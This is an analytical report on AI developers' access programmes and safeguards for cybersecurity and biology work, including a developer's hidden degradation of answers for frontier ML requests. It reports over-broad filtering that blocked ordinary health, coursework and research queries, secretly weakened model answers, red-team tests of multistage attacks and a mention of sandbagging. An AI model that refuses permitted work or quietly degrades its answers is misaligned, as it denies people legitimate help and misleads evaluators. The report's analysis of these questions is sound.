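People outside the programme can still use public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. No tier permits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference or any request with a stated malicious purpose. Safeguards on other subjects, such as biology, still apply to members. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant to the Specialized tier, but existing Glasswing members move into it without a new review for the models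 they already use.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested what each tier allows. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges that require a multistage attack. Without membership, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they interrupted 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and 34 succeeded.

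That last result, a 68% success rate, is practically the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports for the model with no safeguards at all. For attacks like these, Anthropic's only remaining protections against a dishonest red team are vetting and monitoring. The Defense result is more reassuring, although someone who joined that tier under false pretences might still succeed occasionally. Every task in the test was an attack, so it doesn't show how smoothly honest defenders can work in that tier. Anthropic admits that approved members may still be blocked from work their tier allows.

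### Giving defenders the results

Many companies want their software repaired but don't want to question a model about exploits. Anthropic argues that the risk is greatest when users can access a model directly and try to steer it, and that someone who receives only a patch or an alert can do much less harm. Since August, customers on its Enterprise plan have been able to use Claude Security to scan their own code with Mythos 5. Claude Security returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but customers can't give Mythos other instructions. Anthropic is also helping security vendors build Mythos into their products on the same principle.

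OpenAI also started a partner programme in June that lets vetted security companies use its models to protect their customers, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports. In November it added two products, Daybreak Red Team and Defense Factory. Daybreak Red Team, which is separate from the Daybreak Red tier, uses agents to examine a customer's web application, confirm flaws and check whether a patch stops the exploit, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). Defense Factory drafts patches for engineers to review.

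Some products give customers the model's results but not access to the model, much as some laboratories print DNA to order without handing over the printer. This greatly limits what users can do through the interface, which hardly matters to a hospital that needs a patch. A researcher who wants to try a new way of finding flaws, or to study someone else's code, still needs the model. A list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so these products are safe only if customers scan only the systems they are entitled to scan.

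### The price of access

Companies loosen restrictions for members who provide information about themselves and their work. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's lower tier can be easier to enter. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz reports that Max Justicz, co-founder of the startup Charge Robotics, said he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. The company can use a licence to identify whom to hold responsible, but not to judge his intentions.

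Both companies have also tightened their account security rules, because anyone who takes over a member's account gets its privileges. Since June, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to have protection against phishing, and in August it announced that Daybreak members would need hardware security keys from September. Anthropic requires Defense members to log in with a second proof of identity and to replace their API keys (the passwords programs use) every seven days. From 15 December, they need phishing-resistant logins and can't use long-lived API keys. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also confirm that it runs background checks, controls its testers' devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. A bank probably does all this already, but a firm of five testers may not.

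Data retention is the condition that most affects confidential work. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store their prompts and answers. Anthropic normally doesn't allow this in its programme because it wants to detect misuse, which may only be apparent across a series of requests. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might also come with limits on zero data retention, particularly for customers who use them through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about who is using the model and why.

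Suppose a tester finds a serious flaw in a client's payment system. Until someone repairs the flaw, her conversation with the model describes a way to attack that client. Her contract may forbid her to leave such a record with a third party. The developer also accumulates descriptions of unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to anyone who broke into its systems.

Anthropic plans to offer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control while Anthropic's protections against misuse continue to work. In October it expected to offer this in the autumn, but its programme page still listed the service as forthcoming after Mythos 5.2 was released in November. Until the service is available, an organisation that already has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme without retention for its own internal work.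 Most customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock can't join the programme, because Bedrock doesn't yet let Anthropic's staff review requests flagged by automatic monitoring.

Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Members who use the programme to serve customers without separate approval risk removal. An upper-tier organisation that exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. A company can also change what a tier offers. Justicz complained that OpenAI had recently "nerfed" Daybreak Blue, making it less useful for finding flaws.

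### Who is left out

Researchers objected to the refusals as soon as Fable 5 appeared. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* that asking for secure code was enough to make Fable treat ordinary programming as security work and switch to a weaker model. He suspected it reacted to keywords, though Fable's wide safety margin could have the same effect without them. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch and that some legitimate work would be affected.

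Other companies' models drew similar complaints. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* describes the same problem for people who look for ways to attack systems so that others can fix them. *The safety penalty*, from the security research group Cisco Talos, explains that security teams can't easily avoid the problem because few can afford to build and run comparable models themselves. It advises them to record how often models refuse and plan accordingly. Some people turn to open-weight models without safeguards, and critics point out that attackers can too.

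Independent researchers who specialise in attacks have the most reason to complain. Anthropic lets them apply only for Defense Access, whatever they have found in the past. To write exploits with Claude, they would have to join an organisation or found a company. That company would need a recognised accreditation, a membership or a recent public credit for finding a flaw, in its own name. Otherwise it would need at least a year of registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work. These are reasonable ways to identify a professional firm, but they measure how established it is more directly than how skilled or honest its people are.

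Some organisations may fail verification for reasons unrelated to their qualifications. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists several, including a main business outside defence, a risk that a government could compel access, and customers who are mostly military, intelligence or police bodies.

The broadest criticism is that the laboratories now choose who competes in security. Axios argued in June that a security company's advantage used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Customers will notice if a security vendor with access finds flaws that its competitors can't.

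OpenAI had answered this criticism before Axios made it. In April it wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised objective criteria such as identity checks. Fouad Matin, one of its security researchers, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers". The lower tier fits that principle fairly well, since a hobbyist could join with a driver's licence, but GPT-6 Cyber does not, because it went first to customers OpenAI had selected. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names mostly large banks and technology firms as early members, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cisco and CrowdStrike, although smaller specialists such as Trail of Bits received credits to pay for using the models.

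Anthropic has responded by widening access in stages, and Defense Access is now open to many of the people Glasswing left out. Its rules for vendors are harder to defend against the charge. A firm that wants to use its access on behalf of clients needs separate approval for each service, and may not yet sell a product in which customers prompt the model. Anthropic also sells its own scanner, Claude Security, so it sets the terms for companies that may compete with it. The rules have a safety purpose, since a vendor could otherwise pass the restricted functions on to anyone, and they are not evidence that Anthropic has turned away a rival.

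### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of them are rated critical or high severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher, because the figures come from a survey of only some partners.

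The survey produced only 33 reports, and organisations classified their findings in different ways. The programme has more than 200 members, so multiplying the number of flaws reported by five or six would give the right total if the other members had found as many on average as those that replied. That total could easily be too high, because members with a lot to report may have been more likely to reply.

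OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. The company's published results cover less but are easier to check. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated highly severe, and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux's kernel, the core of the operating system. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a European review that used several companies' models to examine 27 software projects, in which maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers, and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks the team had already observed.

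These totals don't show how many flaws the same people would have found with public models. Firefox is the best evidence that the restricted models add something, because Mozilla had already hardened the browser with several earlier generations of AI. But OpenAI also used a great deal of computing power for the work, which may explain part of the result.

Justicz's experience suggests that researchers can do a lot with less access. Using GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue, he gave the model code in which he had once found a flaw and asked it to find others at least as serious. Two hours later it returned a severe one that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. The maintainers fixed it. He spent about $5,000 in all and found several exploits. His case supports wide access, because he was a hobbyist no laboratory would have handpicked, and he made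 many servers safer. However, someone with worse intentions might have passed the same identity check and found the same flaws.

Defenders now find flaws faster than they can repair them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches by October for the roughly 134,500 flaws that Anthropic and its partners had found, or about 7 patches for every 100 flaws. The share of flaws repaired may be higher, since one patch can fix several. OpenAI has since offered defenders $1 billion in credits, and Anthropic has set up a $35 million credit fund for securing open-source software. Credits pay for a model's work, but maintainers, many of them volunteers, still have to review each patch. The head start from Glasswing protects defenders only if they repair a flaw before attackers find it.

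## What have the limits done to biology research?

A security tester can show a contract in which a system's owner agrees to the attack, but a pathogen has no owner who could give a biologist similar permission. Her employer can vouch for her, though her questions to a model may look the same whether she is working on a medicine or a weapon.

### Why biology has no clean boundary

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of medicines that began with something dangerous. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A rule against studying the venom would have prevented the drug's development.

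Gene therapy poses the same difficulty. Many treatments carry a working gene into a patient's cells inside the shell of a virus. Some patients have already been exposed to that virus and have antibodies against it, so researchers look for altered shells that the antibodies don't block. The same property would be alarming in a virus that can spread. The shell in a treatment can't reproduce, but a general question about antibodies and viral shells doesn't show which kind of virus the person means.

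Lists of known pathogens and toxins help only with known threats. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that keyword filters and checks on a model's output suit biology badly, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein or genetic sequence will do. A filter can recognise the name of a virus, but not a harmful function that biologists themselves couldn't identify from the sequence.

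### Fable 5 from June to August

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, which its apps sent to Opus 4.8 instead. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic had invited the backlash by presenting the model as a leap forward for drug discovery. HLTH (2026) explains that researchers had obtained the drug-discovery results with Mythos 5, which most biologists couldn't use.

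The filter also affected people outside laboratories. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on the blog Cremieux, an anonymous biologist complained that the filter blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also suspected that a user's past interest in biology could be enough to trigger it. Anthropic has not confirmed this, but it largely conceded the first complaint in August, saying that users would see far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms, lab results or biology lessons.

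Anthropic gave several reasons for such a broad filter. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable elsewhere. Such actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. The company also cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. Building a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone else by weeks or months.

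The argument about delay is a good reason to launch with a crude filter but not to keep one. The argument about state programmes supports vetting users more than blocking homework questions, because a government's virologists are the people best able to phrase requests professionally and have no need to pose as students.

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the filter with a retrained classifier. It had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then used the revised rules to produce new training examples, trained the classifier on them and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic could correct the filter in weeks because it didn't have to change Fable itself.

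The limits still blocked professional research. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic admitted that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Some harmless questions also stayed blocked as part of the safety margin.

### What the 85% measures

Anthropic reported that in its tests the new filter reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. This overall figure doesn't show whether researchers benefited. Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks, 850 for patients, students and doctors and 150 for research laboratories. If the new filter eliminated all 850 of the first group's fallbacks and none of the laboratories', the total would still fall by 85%.

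These numbers are invented, but the real change went in the same direction, because Anthropic aimed the revision at health, education and clinical work. The 85% figure is good evidence that ordinary users gained a lot, but it doesn't show what happened in laboratories, where Anthropic meant to keep the block.

Proving their identity didn't get laboratories past the limits on biology at that stage either. In late August Anthropic offered verified academic and non-profit laboratories a plan for their members and invited researchers to apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Applicants for the plan had to be principal investigators (the scientists in charge of laboratories) or the equivalent. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* states that biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus-class models for the time being.

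### The routes for vetted biologists

Both companies now run programmes that give selected biologists more than the public gets.

| Programme | Who can join | What members get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide; at first only American companies | A model specialised in life-science research |
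| OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified developers of defences against biological threats, worldwide | GPT-Rosalind at OpenAI's expense, and help with launching their products |
| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions that have a service agreement with OpenAI | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |

Anthropic developed its access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August. In September, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, researchers could join only by invitation. By mid-November Anthropic was asking life scientists to apply, and the programme covered the new Mythos 5.2.

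For some members, the looser safeguards may matter more than the stronger model. In Anthropic's protein-design test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, compared with 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 79.1% for the previous Mythos. Judging by this test, a protein designer who had only Opus 5.5 would lose little if its safeguards didn't block her work. The gap may be wider on other tasks.

Confidentiality is a harder problem because Anthropic's 30-day data retention applies here too, and a drug company's prompts may describe molecules it hasn't yet patented. Some security customers may keep an existing exemption for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic announced this only for its cybersecurity programme.

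OpenAI restricts access to a specialised model, GPT‑Rosalind, as well as to a version of its general one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the model in April, with Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among the first users. To use it, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff in a secure environment. In September OpenAI opened access to eligible organisations outside the United States.

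At launch, GPT-Rosalind gave its users only a limited advantage over researchers without access. It beat OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills such as finding literature and designing protocols. For another test, the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished RNA sequences and 57 earlier scores from human experts. GPT-Rosalind's submissions ranked above the 95th percentile for predicting what a sequence does and at about the 84th for producing new ones. OpenAI counted only the best of ten submissions, which overstates the model's performance for users who can't tell which of ten answers is best. OpenAI also released a free plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 databases and biology tools, so researchers could use those tools without membership.

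OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards on its ordinary models "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. OpenAI reviews an institution's governance and its biosafety and security controls before loosening these safeguards.

Defenders often need the same knowledge that filters flag. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. To stop a dangerous order, its system has to work out what an unfamiliar sequence might do, and the company wants GPT-Rosalind to help assess the threat. OpenAI has also given access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemics. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen altered enzymes for treatments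 and to characterise emerging threats.

### Can an institution vouch for a scientist?

Feldman and colleagues would make vetting the main safeguard. They borrow from banking, where anti-money-laundering rules require banks to know their customers. In the first of their three tiers, research institutions vouch for scientists, and the wider scheme also monitors how people use the tools. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, likewise link access to AI tools with the managed access life scientists already know. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that such controls could reduce both mistaken refusals and answers given to people who shouldn't have them.

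A developer who knows its users can set different limits for different people, but it must sort them correctly, and affiliation isn't always enough to do that. In September Anthropic announced that it had blocked researchers whose work might have contributed to biological weapons. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Some had tried to hide the purpose of their work. Checking credentials alone might have let them through, because they were real scientists with real employers.

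One case reportedly involved a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to genetically modify the chikungunya virus. Researchers write such proposals to get permission and money from institutions that will read them closely, so a proposal would be an odd way to pursue a secret weapon. However, a state weapons programme could also have grant committees. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted by Common Dreams, skilled actors use biology's dual-use nature to keep "a kind of 'plausible deniability'". The same ambiguity would make it hard for an innocent virologist whom Anthropic blocked to clear her name.

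Institutional vetting also favours people who belong to an institution. OpenAI lets individual security professionals join the lower tier of its Daybreak programme, but GPT-Rosalind and the special-access programme are for organisations. A biologist between jobs, or one at a small college without a security department, may be trustworthy but have nobody to vouch for her. Requiring an institution is easier to justify in biology than in security, because dangerous laboratory work needs premises and supervision anyway. That reason is weaker for someone who only analyses data on a computer.

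### The case against the limits

The anonymous biologist argues that Anthropic has asked scientists to accept a large, certain loss on the basis of evidence they can't inspect. Nearly all technology has harmful uses, the biologist says, so a developer who wants to restrict a technology should have to show that its balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad. Anthropic publishes scores from tests such as "DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion", but outsiders can't see the questions, the model's answers or the grading. The biologist also doubts that a high score on a multiple-choice virology test indicates danger.

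To judge the quality of the hidden tests, the biologist examined BioMysteryBench, an Anthropic test of data analysis in biology that outsiders can see. One question asks which human organ a dataset came from, but several of the genes belong to mice. The answer to another is a sample said to be contaminated with a certain bacterium, but the biologist found an almost perfect match to a fungus. The biologist reports finding several such problems within an hour, but admits that some of the criticisms may be mistaken.

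These errors are embarrassing, but they are indirect evidence about the safety tests, which other people may have written and checked more carefully. They also don't show whether the safety tests overstate or understate a model's abilities. A wrong answer key usually makes a capable model look weaker than it is. The complaint about secrecy is stronger. Anthropic has a reason to hide questions that might teach someone to evade DNA screening, but it could show them to outside scientists under a confidentiality agreement.

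The biologist's other main argument is that intelligence doesn't remove the slow physical work. Researchers still have to run experiments, and an ideal drug may exist among an astronomical number of possible molecules without anyone being able to find it by reasoning alone. The biologist therefore expects abilities to grow gradually, giving governments time to respond to actual harm. The post cites essays by Mechanize on this point without treating the company as an interested party, although Mechanize sponsored the post and sells training environments and tests to AI laboratories.

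If laboratory work limits progress this much, however, the filter can't be slowing medicine much either. The biologist also writes that frontier models could save millions of lives through biology. Anyone who believes this has to explain why the same help wouldn't speed up work on a weapon. One plausible explanation is that drug companies have the laboratories and staff to use a model's advice, which most would-be attackers lack. But a weapon doesn't have to be safe or get through years of trials, as a medicine does.

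Anthropic's own biology work gives critics another argument. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results from the company's Mythos and Opus models, and acknowledges that its most capable model blocked life-science research for outside users. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, which carries a Reuters interview, reports that the company has built a laboratory for physical experiments, bought the startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock and announced plans for its own preclinical drug work. A spokesperson said that the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery, but some companies that apply for access may be applying to a future competitor. Anthropic can supervise its own staff more closely than other organizations' staff, which justifies giving its staff earlier access but not making everyone else wait a long time.

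### The case for caution

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies how to prevent pandemics and tests AI models for biological risks, argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that a model can carry out a cyberattack directly, so its danger is fairly easy to observe. Biological harm requires someone to obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory. This gives some protection now, but it also means that no single test result will show when models become dangerous, and waiting for clear proof could mean waiting for an outbreak. The harm could also be much worse than that of a cyberattack, because a pathogen copies itself and defences against it may come too late.

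SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines several tests related to biological risk, covering abilities such as solving problems in laboratory work and writing code for laboratory machines. Scores have risen clearly over successive generations of models, although some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers added safeguards and a refusal counts as a failure. A model's score with its safeguards on therefore probably understates what someone could do with it after getting past them.

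The index is better evidence that models know more than that they are more dangerous. A model may explain why an experiment failed without enabling a beginner to make it work, and laboratory trials of whether models help beginners in this way have given mixed results. SecureBio treats the uncertainty as a reason to prepare early. It wants unverified users denied access to advanced biological capabilities by default, and the federal government to encourage outside testing. As an organisation that tests models, SecureBio would benefit from the second proposal, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

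SecureBio also wants tests of whether models still answer harmless biology questions. A developer that reports only how many dangerous requests its filter stopped has no reason to notice when the filter also blocks a student's homework question. SecureBio and the anonymous biologist agree on more than their tone suggests, since the biologist's main demand is also for evidence that outsiders can check.

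### The Mythos 5.1 risk assessment

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September shows how much depends on private judgement. The company concluded that the model couldn't replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to create a new chemical or biological weapon, and so fell short of the threshold it calls CB-2. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that this conclusion was probably right but criticised how Anthropic had reached it.

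The result relied heavily on a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, who worked with the model and judged its advice. Only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also found no sign that Anthropic had asked an outside organisation to check the chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders a nearly final version of the model to assess other risks.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences, had underestimated the model. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task. The model had a two-hour limit on its use of tools, access to a specialised processor and an allowance of one million tokens, which would cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's prices. Anthropic pays scientists in this field the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour, so each participant's time was worth $300 to $750. The reviewers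 estimated that the humans had received two to ten times the model's resources. A larger allowance might have raised the model's score.

The reviewers worried that Anthropic might be missing a danger, while the anonymous biologist thought it was exaggerating one. Neither could settle the question from what Anthropic had published, but outside scientists with access to the full results could tell whether the tests underestimated or overestimated the danger.

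The biology filter still has a purpose despite the CB-2 finding. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, which is a lower threshold. That supports limits on known pathogens and toxins fairly directly. It gives weaker support for blocking the design of new molecules, work that matters a great deal to drug developers. Uncertainty in the assessment may justify some caution there too, but the case is less secure.

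### When another model answers

Even a scientist who accepts the limits has to deal with their effect on her data. Suppose that she wants to know whether Fable is less accurate about toxins than about nutrition, and asks it 100 questions on each. Fable would answer 90% of the nutrition questions correctly and 80% of the toxin questions, a difference of 10 points. But the classifier sends 60 of the toxin questions to a weaker model that answers only 65% of them correctly. If the questions are equally hard, the result for toxins is:

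(40 × 80%) + (60 × 65%) = 32 + 39 = 71 correct answers out of 100

She would report a difference of 19 points, but nearly half of it would come from the change of model. Adding more questions wouldn't fix this, because the classifier systematically redirects questions on the subject she wants to study.

If the interface tells her about each switch, she can separate the two models' answers. Without that notice, she would probably blame Fable for the weaker model's mistakes. But discarding the 60 redirected answers may create a new error, because the remaining 40 are for the questions the classifier rated most harmless, which may also be easier. A safer design puts all 200 questions to one model that will answer them, even if it is the weaker one.

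The model that answers can also change from month to month while the product's name stays the same. In June, an app user who asked Fable 5 about a blood test might have received an answer from Opus 4.8. By early August, the same question could have gone to Opus 5. After the revision, Fable 5 would probably have answered it itself. Two laboratories whose methods sections both name Fable 5 might therefore have tested different models.

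Long automated analyses are especially vulnerable to a change of model because each step builds on earlier ones. If an analysis has 20 steps and each has an independent 2% chance of falling back to another model, about a third of runs will include at least one such step. Anthropic warns in *Claude Science (beta)*, the page for its research app, that a different Claude model may handle some sensitive life-science requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science AI workbench*, every output in the app has an auditable history of how it was made. Scientists can use that history to find the affected steps only if it names the model used for each one.

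IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record exact model identifiers, times and fallbacks, and to repeat analyses that matter. A useful record would contain:

- the model that actually answered each request, as well as the model requested
- the date and time, because the developer may change the filter or the fallback model
- every block and fallback, with the reason if the interface gives one
- the full prompts, settings and answers
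- the kind of access, including any vetting programme that loosened the safeguards

The last item matters because a vetted laboratory may publish a result from Mythos that a colleague can't reproduce with Fable, although the two models have the same weights. If the laboratory publishes the saved answers, others can check its analysis but can't rerun the experiment. To make a rerun possible, the laboratory would have to repeat its main experiment on a model anyone can use, and report the difference if the result doesn't hold.

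## Should a restriction be visible to the person it affects?

A biologist who used Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps could see when another model had answered her. But when Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, it didn't tell people who wanted help developing frontier language models (the most capable ones) that their requests were restricted. Fable answered them itself, but Anthropic had deliberately made those answers less useful. Within two days, the company stopped hiding this limit but kept it in place.

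### What Anthropic hid

Anthropic announced the policy in the 319-page system card, on page 13 according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) preserved the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The limit applied to requests aimed at frontier development, such as building the systems for a model's first and largest round of training, spreading training across many computers, or designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

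The passage listed three possible ways to weaken an answer. Prompt modification changes the request before the model reads it. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the system adds to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small number of weights, so producing an altered version of the model takes little compute. Anthropic didn't say how much worse the answers would be.

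This hidden limit applied to people who wanted Fable's help with engineering a model. A separate filter, which did notify users, applied to distillation, or training a model on Fable's answers. Both hinder competitors. Anthropic had disclosed the policy behind the hidden limit and had written that Fable would not fall back to another model. It hid only whether the limit had affected a particular answer. Some press reports got the mechanism wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the documentation didn't mention this.

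The estimate of 0.03% is an average over everyone, so the limit could affect a much larger share of some organisations' requests. If 0.1% of organisations received all the weakened answers, and each sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would affect 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). Organisations that develop models probably send far more traffic than average, which would lower the share, but at ten times the average it would still be 3%.

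### From launch to reversal

Criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes both open-source researchers and people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. On 10 June Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the limit visible. By 11 June it had revised the system card. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, with a notice each time, and the API would return a reason for each refusal.

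In the revised card, Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. A spokesperson gave the press a second reason, saying that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude should not help adversaries close the gap (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

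The limit is still in force. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, describes the restricted tasks as a narrow set that includes distributed training, chip design and low-level code for "certain non-standard chips". That last item fits the national-security explanation. App users see a notice and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. For programmers, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the reason code `frontier_llm`, separate from the code for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic warns there that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the limit.

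### The case for hiding a limit

Anthropic apologised for its original choice to hide the safeguard, but also defended it. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company argued that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden one could be narrower, which allowed an earlier release and very few false positives. thezvi accepts this reasoning and makes the same point about Fable's other classifiers.

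Hiding a restriction has the advantage of making its boundary harder to find. Suppose a restriction lowers a model's success rate on a task from 80% to 60%, and a user wants to know which of two requests triggers it. If the restriction is visible, the user can find out by trying each request once. If it is hidden, the user needs about 80 attempts at each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

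But a company that trains frontier models can easily afford 160 requests, and it knows from its own work what a good answer looks like. A student who gets one poor answer has no reason to run the test and will probably blame the model or her own question. Secrecy therefore tends to mislead ordinary users for longer than the well-funded rivals it is meant to stop.

Anthropic also predicted that a visible limit would produce more false positives while it improved the classifiers. By September it reported that AI development was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. The increase may therefore have been small, or at least temporary. However, Anthropic hasn't published the rate, and its page for programmers refers to low "volumes" of false positives, which is weaker evidence because a limit that affects 0.03% of traffic will produce a low volume of mistakes even if most of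 its blocks are mistaken. It is also unclear how many of the intended targets now get through.

### How a hidden limit spoils a comparison

Several critics objected mainly to the deception. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning research without telling the user. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". A secretly worse answer harms a researcher who measures models more than a refusal does, because she will record it as a result.

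In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Its score is the original training time divided by the best time it achieves while the program still works correctly. In June 2026, Mythos 5 averaged 69.6, Opus 4.7 averaged 50.7 and Opus 4.8 averaged 32.6, each over about 30 trials.

Suppose an outside evaluator uses this test to compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.7, the classifier mistakes the evaluation for frontier development, and the hidden limit lowers Fable's score by 40%. Without the limit, Fable should score about 69.6, because it has the same weights as Mythos 5.

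| Treatment of Fable's requests | Score under Fable's name | Score for Opus 4.7 | What the evaluator concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 69.6 | 50.7 | Fable is 37% better |
| Hidden weakening | 41.8 | 50.7 | Opus 4.7 is 21% better |
| Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | 32.6 | 50.7 | Fable did not answer, so there is no comparison |

The hidden limit reverses the ranking, and further trials would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion. With a visible fallback, the score is even lower, but she can see that it came from Opus 4.8. She can then report that she has no result for Fable, or ask Anthropic for access without the limit.

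Anthropic has had a similar problem with this test. Earlier runs used whatever processor was available. When Anthropic ran every trial on the same kind, Opus 4.7's score rose from 34.8 to 50.7. The company could find and correct the fault because it controlled the machines, but an outside evaluator can't inspect a hidden limit in the same way.

The mistake could be more serious in a safety evaluation. Evaluators test a model's skill at AI research partly to learn whether it could speed up the creation of more powerful models. A hidden limit would make the model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than the version its developer uses. Evaluators could also mistake the limit for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can, because both produce unexpectedly weak work on one subject.

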